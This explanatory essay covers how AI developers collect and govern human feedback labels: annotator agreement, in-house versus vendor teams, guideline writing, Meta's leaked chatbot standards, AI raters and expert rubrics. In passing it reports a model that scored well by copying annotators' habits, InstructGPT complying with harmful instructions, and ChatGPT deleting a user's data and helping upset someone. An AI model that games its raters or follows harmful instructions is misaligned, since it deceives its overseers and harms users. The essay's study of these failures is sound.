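After the adjustment, the researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both years, but agreement between researchers and annotators improved a great deal. The steady agreement among researchers suggests the task was about as ambiguous as before. The 77% applies to one set of summaries the researchers had labeled especially heavily. For the training data as a whole, Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73%, or 0.46 after the adjustment, still far above 0.17.

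In 2019, annotators also seemed to agree with one another on Reddit summaries more than with the researchers. The margin of error is wide, so this could be chance. If the difference is real, the annotators shared a standard that differed from the researchers', and a manager who measured only agreement among annotators would have had trouble noticing.

In 2020, the researchers selected annotators who agreed with them, so some increase in agreement was almost certain. The increase shows that they found people who judged summaries much as they did, which was their aim. It is impossible to tell how much of it came from selecting people and how much from talking to them.

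Several other things changed as well:

- Annotators labeled large batches between training runs instead of labeling while the model trained.
- They compared two summaries at a time instead of four, and the researchers left out comparisons in which either rater was indifferent when calculating agreement.
- Before reading a post, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording.
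- OpenAI hired through Upwork and Lionbridge as well as Scale AI, paid by the hour and built its own labeling website.
- The Reddit posts went through stricter filtering, and the human-written summaries had to be between 24 and 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).
- The models were larger, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters compared with 774 million, and had a newer design.
- Reinforcement learning began from a model that had already practiced on human-written summaries. In 2019, the main runs began from the pretrained model.
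- The researchers made technical changes to the reinforcement learning itself.

Every item on the list could have contributed to any improvement in the finished model. The rise in agreement has fewer possible explanations, because a larger model can't directly make two people agree, though it can change the summaries they compare.

Someone who saw only the usual measure of success, how often annotators preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones, might wrongly conclude that the 2019 model was better. Annotators preferred the 2019 copying model's summaries 96% of the time. In 2020, they preferred the smaller model's summaries 61% of the time and the larger model's about 65% of the time after a correction for length. The human-written summaries had gone through different filters, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a researcher who had read the copied summaries would know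 not to trust the 96%.

Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out annotators who agreed with them less often did not improve the reward model's accuracy, and leaving out labels that annotators had given with low confidence reduced it. This suggests that, once annotators understand the task, a developer may do better to collect more labels than to keep removing imperfect ones. It doesn't show that careless labels are harmless, because the researchers had already dismissed the weakest annotators.

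Collecting data through this close relationship took thousands of annotator hours and a significant amount of researchers' time. As a result, Stiennon and colleagues couldn't collect an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries to test whether training on those would have worked as well. They also didn't repeat the experiment with a separate data team in charge.

### The training run that annotators could not stop

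Researchers who control both the data and the model can still miss a serious error. In another of the 2019 experiments, GPT-2 was being trained to continue book passages in a positive and happy way. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganizing their code, so training favored the continuations that annotators would like least. Reversing the reward alone would usually have led to gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for straying from the original model, so the text stayed fluent.

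Following their guidelines, annotators treated sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when it was continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep and found out after the run had finished.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets a worker stop the assembly line. It would have let any annotator halt the run. The annotators' job was to read what the model wrote, but they had no such mechanism.

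Closer contact between researchers and annotators might not have helped here, since the guidelines were clear and the annotators followed them. The annotators needed the authority to act on what they saw, or at least a way to wake someone up. Collecting labels in batches, which made quality control easier in 2020, would also make these measures less useful, because annotators no longer see a model's answers during a run, so someone else or an automatic check has to monitor it.

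One drawback of an Andon cord is that a single annotator could stop an expensive run over something harmless, since models often write strange things early in training. A developer could require two or three people to object before a run stops, or let one objection pause the run until a researcher looks at it.

### Meta and xAI move annotation in-house

A company can also employ its own annotators. This keeps the work inside the company without necessarily bringing it closer to the researchers.

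Meta first moved closer to a vendor by buying a 49% stake in Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta. Other customers began to leave Scale. *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it had decided to leave before the deal. ForkLog's *OpenAI Ends Partnership with Scale AI Following Meta Deal*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI had been looking for suppliers who could support more complex models. This is a departing customer's explanation and doesn't establish that Scale's data was poor.

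The episode does show that a developer relying on an outside data team risks having a competitor buy a stake in that team. Guidelines and training tasks reveal what a developer is trying to teach its models. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* reports that Scale had also left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in online documents that outsiders could open and, in some cases, edit. OpenAI denied that it was leaving Scale because Meta might gain access to its trade secrets.

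In 2026, Meta moved about 6,500 of its engineers and product managers into a new unit called Applied AI, where they wrote test questions and programming exercises for training its models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, preferred employees to outside contractors because he considered employees much more capable on average, according to IT之家's *强制抽调员工组建AI团队，Meta内部怨声载道* (2026), a Chinese summary of WIRED's reporting. Meta said in an internal notice that its models were still worse than people at technical work such as programming and needed to learn from real examples.

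Many of the engineers hated it. They had to join the unit or leave the company, and some called themselves draftees. In June, someone interrupted an internal livestream to insult an executive. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that even the chief technology officer called the reorganization "atrocious." Zuckerberg acknowledged the distress in a memo and said the changes were meant to strengthen Meta's work on AI, according to *'Most People Find The Work Soul-Crushing'* (Kanchwala).

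The engineers' anger is weaker evidence that data work still has low status than it looks, because they had other reasons to be angry. Meta had been laying people off, some managers in the new unit had as many as 50 people under them, and the company was recording employees' clicks and keystrokes for training data. Orosz (2026), in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, blames the company's leadership for wrecking an engineering culture in which people had been free to do good work. Engineers who had chosen the job and had some say over the data might have felt differently.

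These reports are more about morale than data quality. Skilled engineers can probably write harder programming problems than most contractors, but they may do it badly if they resent the task. The transfer also didn't obviously give them any of the four powers. The unit answers to the chief technology officer, while Wang leads Meta's Superintelligence Labs, so the people writing the exercises and the people training the models may have different bosses.

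xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, ran annotation in-house from early on, and its annotators, whom it calls AI tutors, were its largest team. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports that xAI added about 700 people to that team between February and September 2025. That September, xAI told employees it was cutting back on generalist tutors. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* summarizes a Business Insider report that at least 500 people lost their jobs.

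When asked for comment, xAI pointed to a public post announcing that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, hiring in science, finance, medicine, safety and other fields. xAI presented the layoffs as a change in the kind of annotator it needed, which is plausible, since a generalist can't check a difficult medical answer. It is unclear whether xAI reached its target. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company later paused this hiring, but an article on an investment website is weak evidence.

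The layoffs show that annotators can be employees on a company's largest team and still not have secure positions. If the people who left knew the reasons behind the guidelines, xAI may also have lost some of that knowledge. The layoffs don't show whether Grok got better or worse.

### The case for a separate team

The simplest argument for a separate team is scale. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 comparisons from their whole project. If a company collects 100,000 comparisons a week and wants a researcher to repeat 2% of them, at two minutes each, that takes about 67 hours a week, not counting time spent answering questions in the chat room. A specialist team can take over most of this work and leave the researchers to examine a smaller sample.

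A shared team also avoids paying repeatedly to find good annotators. Ziegler and colleagues noted that testing annotators for a short training run could easily take more labels than the training itself. Scale AI could spread that cost over several tasks by identifying people who consistently did well. An internal team that serves several research groups could do the same, and wouldn't have to hide its methods from them.

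Researchers may also lack the skills to collect data well. A university teacher told Sambasivan and colleagues that computer scientists never receive training in data collection. A specialist who has run 20 labeling projects is more likely to notice that a question is ambiguous or that an annotator is guessing. That experience helps less with predicting what the model will learn from a labeling rule.

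Separate research groups can easily give annotators contradictory instructions. One group might reward an answer that admits uncertainty, while another rewards a short, direct one. A central team could see both sets of guidelines and ask which rule should apply. But a common standard can also spread a mistake. If the central team wrongly tells everyone to reward humility, there may be no group left with different results to compare against.

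Treating annotators well is another reason to give the work to specialists. A researcher with a deadline has little reason to spend time on pay, training and complaints, while a permanent team can routinely apply common rules like DeepMind's. Such a team doesn't guarantee good treatment, as the experience of xAI's tutors shows, and researchers can treat annotators well without one. In 2020, OpenAI's summarization researchers paid annotators for training and for every hour worked, regardless of how many comparisons they finished.

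Independence may matter most for alignment, because people who want a model to succeed shouldn't be the only ones who judge it. Ziegler and colleagues regularly labeled their own model's answers because they trusted themselves to try honestly, but they were uneasy about publishing the results and mostly left them out. They also warned against relying on evaluations by annotators from the same vendor that supplied the training labels. A model can learn those annotators' habits and score well with them without being good, which is roughly what the copying model did.

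The closer relationship in 2020 didn't solve this problem. OpenAI trained annotators to agree with its researchers, kept the ones who did, and then had them judge the finished summaries. Their approval is good evidence that the model met the researchers' standard, which is probably fine for summaries of Reddit posts. But Stiennon and colleagues themselves wrote that researchers' labels shouldn't be the gold standard for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, and that people from the groups a model affects should help define good behavior.

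One compromise is to divide the data by purpose. Researchers could stay close to the annotators who produce training data, where quick conversation and a feel for the model are most useful. A separate team could recruit different people to evaluate the finished model and write its own guidelines for them without checking whether the researchers agree. The company would have to pay for two groups of annotators, and when their judgments differed, someone would have to work out whether the problem was in the model or the guidelines.

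## Writing the guidelines and rubrics that define a good answer

Someone has to write down what counts as a good answer, whoever collects the labels. Almost anyone could endorse the aim of a helpful, truthful and harmless model, but annotators can't work out from that aim alone whether to prefer a hedged answer to a direct one. The writer of the guidelines has to settle many such questions, and may settle some without noticing.

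### From an aim to a rule

OpenAI published long excerpts from the guidelines for InstructGPT's final evaluation. They start with the objective that outputs should be helpful, truthful and harmless, and then define each word. A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps with the task. A truthful one is accurate and doesn't mislead. A harmless one doesn't hurt people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or institutions that people depend on.

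These definitions are still broad, so the researchers added examples. A helpful answer shouldn't assume that "football" means the American game. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer should reject the premise, and replying that it isn't totally clear would be misleading. InstructGPT was bad at rejecting false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories and attributed some of them to experts. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that few of the training prompts contained false premises. If so, even a good example in the training guidelines would have had little effect, because annotators would rarely have had a chance to apply it.

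Because the three aims can conflict, the guidelines also rank them. For most tasks, being truthful and harmless matters more than being helpful. Annotators should prefer a less truthful or harmless output only if it is much more helpful, the shortfall is slight, and the task doesn't involve a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. Suppose one recipe is complete but gets the history of the dish slightly wrong, while another is accurate but leaves out the oven temperature. The annotator should pick the complete one. If the question were about a drug and the slight error concerned its side effects, the annotator should pick the accurate answer. For borderline cases, the guidelines suggest that annotators ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

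Chalkidis found that developers rarely specify which objective takes priority when two conflict. InstructGPT's documentation is unusually open about this. Annotators put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers said the final evaluation reflected what they really cared about. Training a model to refuse requests would have involved difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

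InstructGPT was therefore trained on one set of priorities and evaluated on another. The paper says the model's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be toxic, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The order of priority in the training guidelines probably contributed to this, though nobody retrained the model with the order reversed to check.

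Guidelines also change as people use them. The InstructGPT researchers at first asked annotators whether an output was "potentially harmful," but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. These are easier to answer, but a harm that isn't on the list may go unrecorded.

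Revision can also introduce mistakes. The published instructions for judging toxicity give the scale for how naturally a text continues as 0 to 2, then define it as 1 to 7, and later give 2 as the score for a plausible continuation. The 0-to-2 scoring looks like a leftover from an earlier version. An annotator who followed it literally would score good continuations near the bottom of the 1-to-7 scale.

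### Three views of what annotators are for

Clear rules still leave open whose opinion the annotator should give. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. In the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to examine. In the evidence model, they help the designers learn things such as whether a medical claim is correct or what a community finds offensive. In the authority model, they represent the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves, whether or not the designers agree.

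Each model calls for a different way of collecting labels. The questions in this table are Coyne's examples.

| Purpose of annotation | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own labels | A single verdict is usually enough |
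| Give evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | See whether annotators agree | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Give evidence about community opinion | A representative group, or people who read the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Don't expect agreement with each other or the designers | Keep the percentages |
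| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Don't expect agreement with each other or the designers | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

The differences matter most when annotators and designers disagree. Suppose a model advises a user about fasting for a week. Six of ten annotators call the answer harmful and four call it harmless. The designers read the answer and agree with the four who called it harmless.

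If the annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment, the designers should mark the answer harmless. The six annotators' only task was to predict what the designers wanted, and they failed. The designers should still find out why so many people got it wrong. Perhaps the guidelines warn against extreme diets but don't cover answers that tell the user to see a doctor first, in which case the designers should rewrite the guidelines. The designers could also remove annotators who keep disagreeing with them.

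If the annotators are giving evidence about a fact, the designers should take the six seriously and may have to change their minds. Say the designers were 80% sure that the answer was harmless. Assume also that each annotator is right 70% of the time, whether an answer is harmful or not, and that their mistakes are independent. The odds that the answer is harmful are then

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{6-4} \approx 1.36$$

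or about a 58% chance. The designers should now lean slightly toward calling it harmful. If the annotators are right only 60% of the time, the chance is 36%, and the designers can keep their opinion but should be less sure of it. The assumption of independence is also generous, since people who have read the same misleading guideline will tend to make the same mistake. And if the only two doctors in the group are among the four, their votes should count for more.

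If the designers want to know what the community thinks, the 60% is the finding, and their own opinion has almost no bearing on it. But with only ten people, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points in each direction, so the designers should ask more people before acting.

Under the authority model, a majority vote would oblige the designers to treat the answer as harmful even though they think it is harmless. This holds only if the ten people fairly represent the public and the company has agreed to let them decide. Ten contractors who passed a company's screening test wouldn't qualify. Coyne also doesn't assume a simple majority is always fair. If the answer mainly affects a minority group, its members' votes might deserve extra weight.

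The way a developer records raters' votes can determine how training treats disagreement, even if nobody discusses it. Suppose six of ten raters judge an answer harmful. If the dataset contains all ten votes, the training penalty is lowest when the model estimates a 60% chance that the answer is harmful. If an engineer saves space by recording only the majority's verdict, training pushes that estimate toward 100%, which in effect treats the minority's opinion as noise.

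Coyne thinks the right model depends on the question. A company may reasonably decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because the product and its reputation belong to the company. Deciding whether a dose of medicine is correct requires evidence, and deciding whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy may require public authority. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities. This would cost more, and Coyne acknowledges that someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts in training.

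Annotators also seem to rarely have true authority. One of Coyne's examples is jury learning, a research method that predicts how each annotator would vote and then forms a jury from them. But the practitioner keeps a good deal of power by choosing which groups sit on the jury and in what proportions. Coyne answers this kind of objection by pointing out that governments also set up independent agencies and then let them decide. That is a fair reply in principle, but a company would have to give up its right to overrule the jury.

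A company can also mislead people by mixing the models. It might hire a diverse group of annotators, remove those who disagree with its researchers, and present the remaining labels as the public's view. Coyne warns that this would seem to shift responsibility for the AI model's behavior onto the annotators, even though the company kept most of the control.

### How InstructGPT's researchers kept control of the rules

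InstructGPT is the fullest early account of researchers who owned their guidelines. Coyne classifies it as extension, which fits the researchers' own statement that "we are aligning to our preferences." They wrote the instructions, answered questions about them in a chat room, and chose annotators partly by testing whether the candidates' judgments matched their own.

Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers flagged and ranked the same material themselves, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time on each task and whose written replies averaged 6 out of 7. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective. The researchers also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, because they wanted a team that could recognize offensive language aimed at many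 different people.

Coyne considers that last question a small inconsistency, since people who merely extend the researchers' judgment don't need knowledge of their own. The inconsistency seems sensible, because a researcher may want to avoid insulting Filipinos without knowing everything that would insult them. Coyne allows for this mixture when the designers themselves prefer to follow someone else's standard.

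The hired annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often they agreed with the researchers during the main project, so it can't show whether the screening worked as intended.

Other results suggest that the exact choice of annotators had a modest effect. A group that took no screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did. The researchers also divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out of training. But all the annotators came from the same vendors, so people with very different backgrounds might have produced a larger gap.

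In a voluntary survey, all 19 annotators who responded agreed or strongly agreed that they understood what the instructions told them to do. Yet any two of the annotators would have disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Some of those disagreements were probably close calls between similar outputs, but readers can all find instructions clear and still interpret them differently.

Coyne criticizes the guidelines for telling annotators to judge whether outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless without specifying whose standards to use. This is a little harsh, since pages of definitions and examples follow. But for borderline cases, the guidelines suggest that annotators ask themselves which output they would rather receive, which sounds like a request for a personal preference. An annotator in the Philippines could reasonably wonder whether to answer for themselves or on behalf of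 a researcher in San Francisco.

To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labeled by only one annotator each. The dataset would therefore not have shown the split over the fasting advice. It would have recorded the answer as harmful or harmless depending on which of the ten people saw it. This is tolerable on the extension model, where disagreement is mostly error and errors tend to average out over many items. A company that wanted to measure public opinion, or defer to it, would have to pay for many labels per item.

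Coyne thinks Anthropic's early work was closer to the evidence model. The company chose annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI, and hoped that data from a diverse crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. It also ran a Slack channel where annotators could discuss hard cases with researchers. Coyne points out that this made the annotators' judgments less independent, though the project may have needed the channel.

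### Meta's standards and the limits of approval

At Meta, many more people had to approve the rules. *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, an August 2025 Reuters story carried by Global News, describes an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards." It ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

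Some passages in Meta's standards let chatbots have romantic or sensual conversations with children. The standards prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable but allowed compliments on a child's attractiveness, and one example of an acceptable reply was to an eight-year-old. Meta removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies." Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, including an exception to the ban on hate speech that let chatbots argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

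The document was thorough, pairing acceptable examples with unacceptable ones and giving specific instructions for hard cases. If a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless and covering herself with her hands, the chatbot could instead show her holding an enormous fish. Contractors would probably have found many of these rules easy to apply, and might well have agreed with one another about the examples involving children, but high agreement would have shown only that they understood the rules.

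Jeff Horwitz, who reported the story, described the standards to Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, as an operational document that Meta used to train its model. "Acceptable" meant that an answer was good enough for Meta not to correct the model, even if it wasn't ideal. A bad example in such a document is therefore dangerous even if nobody trains the model to imitate it, because contractors who follow the document won't correct that behavior.

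Meta told Horwitz that the passages were a mistake and that its senior policy staff had not intended to authorize such conversations. If so, Meta had a policy against sexualizing children and a rulebook that contradicted it. A contractor who saw both would probably have followed the rulebook, since it was more specific and several departments had approved it.

The approval gave contractors a common set of rules and left a record of which departments had accepted them. But it didn't guarantee that anyone with the power to remove a passage had read it carefully and thought about what a model would learn from it. In a 200-page document, lawyers could look for legal risks and engineers for rules they couldn't implement, while each assumed that another group had checked the examples about children. Public reports don't show whether this happened at Meta.

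People may also have objected and been overruled. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters story, describes internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against Meta. In January 2024, the head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that portrayed minors, and the global head of safety agreed. According to a summary of a February meeting, Mark Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed." In March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for a parental control to turn the chatbots off, but that the AI product's leaders had refused and called it a "Mark decision."

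Meta accused the attorney general of choosing documents selectively. It said that even these messages showed Zuckerberg directing that sexually explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage ones for romance. The filing included nothing that Zuckerberg wrote. The messages concern the product more than the wording of the standards, so they don't show how the passages got in. If the messages are accurate, Meta's safety staff had input on the rules but couldn't set them.

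Meta later gave its contractors stricter guidelines. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that the new guidelines ban romantic roleplay when the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one. Chatbots may discuss child abuse but may not enable or encourage it. This is better than banning the whole subject, because a child who has suffered abuse may need to ask about it.

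Meta removed the old passages only after a reporter obtained a leaked copy. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that confidential documents like Meta's are some of the best evidence of how AI systems will behave, and he wanted AI companies to be more open about such decisions. Publishing the rules wouldn't guarantee good ones, but an executive might read a passage about children more carefully knowing that parents would read it too.

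### When a model applies the rules

About 40 people applied InstructGPT's guidelines when rating the answers used to train its reward model. They could misread a rule, ask about it or disagree with each other. With an AI rater, a developer puts the rule into a prompt with one or more answers, and a model returns a choice or a score. The developer can train a reward model on these ratings or use them directly as the reward.

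Using an AI rater makes rules much faster to change. If the InstructGPT researchers had reversed the order of priorities in their guidelines after collecting rankings for 33,000 prompts, and each ranking took ten minutes, redoing the rankings would have taken 5,500 hours. With an AI rater, someone can edit a sentence and relabel everything, perhaps the same day, but a bad edit affects the labels just as quickly.

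When a guideline is ambiguous, human annotators warn the developer by disagreeing about it, asking questions in the chat room or complaining. The developer can lose this warning with an AI rater, which may apply one reading of the guideline consistently to a million answers. Using several different models, or rewording the guideline and checking whether the ratings change, can recover some of the warning, but the developer has to think of doing this.

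Anthropic popularized the approach with Constitutional AI in 2022. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, called a constitution. A model criticized and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests using these principles, and the researchers trained it on the improved versions. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fit a principle. Those choices replaced human labels for harmfulness, but human annotators still labeled answers for helpfulness.

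Coyne regards this as a mixture of models. The people who write the principles extend their own judgment through them, and the AI rater supplies a kind of evidence, learned from an enormous amount of human writing, about what words such as "harmful" mean. Coyne adds that the instructions in ordinary RLHF are typically too sparse to express the designers' preferences at all, but InstructGPT's detailed exceptions suggest otherwise. A more important difference is that in Constitutional AI the rater model fills the gaps in the rules instead of an annotator, so whoever chooses that model also has some influence over the labels. Two models given the same principle could rate the fasting advice differently.

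Other versions change who writes the principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to represent the public supplies them, which moves the method toward the authority model. The company can still decide whether to use the result in a product. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a model infers principles from labels people have already given. A developer could use this to compare the rules its annotators seem to follow with the ones it wrote.

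OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in late 2024 for models that reason step by step before they answer. Developers give a model the text of a safety specification and have it reason about how the rules apply to a request. Another model uses the specification to select good examples, and training on these teaches the model to recall the rules without seeing them. Chalkidis notes that people don't have to write examples of the reasoning. The model now learns the specification itself, which also guides the rater.

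### Published specifications

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Developers can use such a document to produce labels because a model can compare any answer with it.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI studied real ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. OpenAI used models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then to assess whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. OpenAI used the method to audit its models and did not treat users' moods as a training target.

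In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't say whether to delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without suggesting a backup, and the user lost data. The judge classified this as a minor violation because, under the Model Spec, the model should ask for clarification when appropriate. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue. This was harder to classify because the closest rule was one against redundant text, and each offer was harmless by itself.

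Cases like these can show where a specification needs a new rule. The InstructGPT researchers learned about unclear rules partly from annotators' questions, whereas OpenAI can now look for such rules in millions of conversations. But a search that starts with unhappy users will probably miss sycophancy, because users who enjoy flattery don't get upset. It can also miss harm to other people. The judges found a conversation in which ChatGPT helped a user try to make a girl cry, but they found it because the user became anxious.

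OpenAI still relied on people to check the rater models, comparing the models' severity scores, from 0 to 7, with labels from human experts. GPT-5 matched the experts better than the older o3, and o3 matched them better than o1. Sheahan concludes that even o1, released about a year earlier, wasn't capable enough for this work. A developer that changes its rater model should therefore repeat the comparison, even if the specification stays the same.

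### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric can list what a good answer to a particular medical question should contain, which is too specific for a specification that covers everything a model does. An expert writes the criteria for one task and assigns points to each, and an AI rater checks which criteria an answer meets. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, used doctors to write the rubrics and a model to apply them. Developers can also use a rubric score as a reward signal in training.

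The points do the same job as the order of priority in InstructGPT's guidelines, but they can fail in a different way. Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take, and a doctor writes this rubric:

- gives the correct maximum dose (5 points);
- warns people with liver disease (3 points);
- mentions other medicines that contain the same drug (2 points);
- uses clear language (2 points).

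Under a medical rubric with four criteria, an answer that gives the correct dose in clear language earns 7 points, the same score as an answer that gets the dose wrong but meets the other three criteria. Doctors would not consider these answers equally good. The rubric's author could fix this by subtracting 10 points for a wrong dose or by making a correct dose a condition for earning any points. InstructGPT's guidelines avoided the problem by telling annotators to put accuracy before helpfulness on high-stakes subjects.

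A rubric makes the expert's reasoning visible in a way that a simple preference between two answers doesn't. If the model starts giving the wrong dose, someone can look up how many points the dose was worth. But the expert's control is limited. Other people may choose the tasks, write the prompt for the AI rater and decide how much the rubric score counts against other reward signals. A doctor who never sees how the rater applied the criteria, or what the model learned from them, may have no way of noticing the problem with the painkiller. (The pay and working conditions of people who write rubrics also affect how carefully they can do it.)

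### Who writes the text that the rater follows

When AI models rate answers, much of the authority that annotators used to share moves to whoever writes the specification, rubric or rater's prompt. Developers name some of these people. Anthropic's 2026 constitution credits Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, as its primary author and lists several colleagues who contributed. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers, so a few people's wording can affect a very large number of labels.

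OpenAI's audit can uncover possible gaps in the Model Spec, but Sheahan doesn't say who decides whether a gap leads to a new rule. Meta's standards listed the departments that approved them, but outsiders still couldn't tell who had written the passages about children.

The prompts given to AI raters usually get less attention than the documents they are based on, although they may affect training more directly. A developer has to choose which parts of a long constitution to include, how to phrase the question and what to do when two principles conflict. Even a narrow instruction can have wide effects, as OpenAI found with its reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality. Someone who writes the constitution but can't inspect the ratings or change the rater's prompt has less control over the model than their role suggests.

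## Handing the guidelines to annotators at outside companies

The people who rated answers for InstructGPT could use a shared chat room to ask the people who wrote their guidelines about a confusing rule. At many annotation companies, an annotator has to ask a team leader, who got the rule from a manager, who got it from the client. Any of them may leave out the reason for the rule or answer a question that the person who wrote the rule needed to hear.

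The closest studies of this chain took place between 2019 and 2022, mostly among people who labeled images, so they are indirect evidence about feedback data. More recent accounts from people who rate chatbots and write rubrics support some but not all of the findings.

### An instruction on its way down

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied two companies that label images. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighborhoods, at the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, and paid the freelancers by the picture. The researchers did several weeks of fieldwork and 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger annotation companies and with staff at a Berlin company that uses labeled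 images.

In one project at the Sofia company, a client in Spain wanted annotators to outline and classify the damage in photographs of cars. The client's instructions passed through two people before they reached the annotators.

| Person | What they knew | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| The client | The planned product | A PDF with step-by-step instructions and example pictures |
| Eva, the annotation company's founder | The instructions, and a guess that the client was making an app for insurance claims | A briefing in English |
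| Ali, who coordinated the project | The instructions but not their purpose | An Arabic translation for those who needed it, and answers on Slack |
| Five annotators | The instructions as Eva and Ali explained them | Finished labels |

Ali didn't ask what the labels were for, because clients' instructions normally contained "all we need." But the purpose can settle cases that the instructions don't cover. Suppose a photograph shows a deep dent with a faint scratch beside it. The annotator should probably include the scratch if the app will estimate the cost of a repair, but the scratch hardly matters if the app will only identify which part of the car needs attention. Annotators who don't know the purpose have to guess, and so would Ali if they asked.

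When the annotators' labels were inconsistent, Ali called them into the office to work through the pictures together. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it couldn't correct them if the whole group had misunderstood what the client wanted.

Another client emailed the company instructions for labeling faces. Annotators had to give each face a sex, an age group and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican." The list had no obvious place for an Arab face, although the annotators came from the Middle East. A 16-year-old fit two of the age groups. Yet the annotators said the task was easy, and Ali couldn't recall anyone asking about it. A manager could easily have taken their silence to mean that the instructions were clear.

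Miceli and colleagues argue that clients impose their categories on annotators, who come to see those categories as natural because the client is paying and seems to know best. People throughout these companies defined quality as doing what the client expects. This is less troubling if the annotators' job is to extend the client's judgment, one of the purposes Coyne distinguishes. Some annotators also wanted the guidance. When a potential client let the Buenos Aires team invent its own categories for vehicles at a gas station, the team struggled with questions such as whether an SUV is a car. The team's quality analyst said they tried to "guess what the client would value the most."

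The more serious problem is that a client can write a bad rule and never hear about it. The researchers didn't check the labels for errors, so they can't say how often this happened.

### A question on its way back

Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, said that when annotators brought her a question she couldn't answer, she asked the team leader, who asked a quality analyst if necessary. If the analyst didn't know either, the question went to a contact at the client's company, who Elisabeth assumed had superiors to consult.

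Each person in this chain can save the next one time by answering a question instead of passing it on. This works well if the answer is in the guidelines, but if the guidelines are wrong, a quick answer hides the problem from the person who could fix it. Suppose four people stand between the annotator and the person who wrote a rule, and each answers half the questions they receive and passes on the rest. Only one question in 16 reaches the rule's writer, who might reasonably conclude that the rule is causing little trouble.

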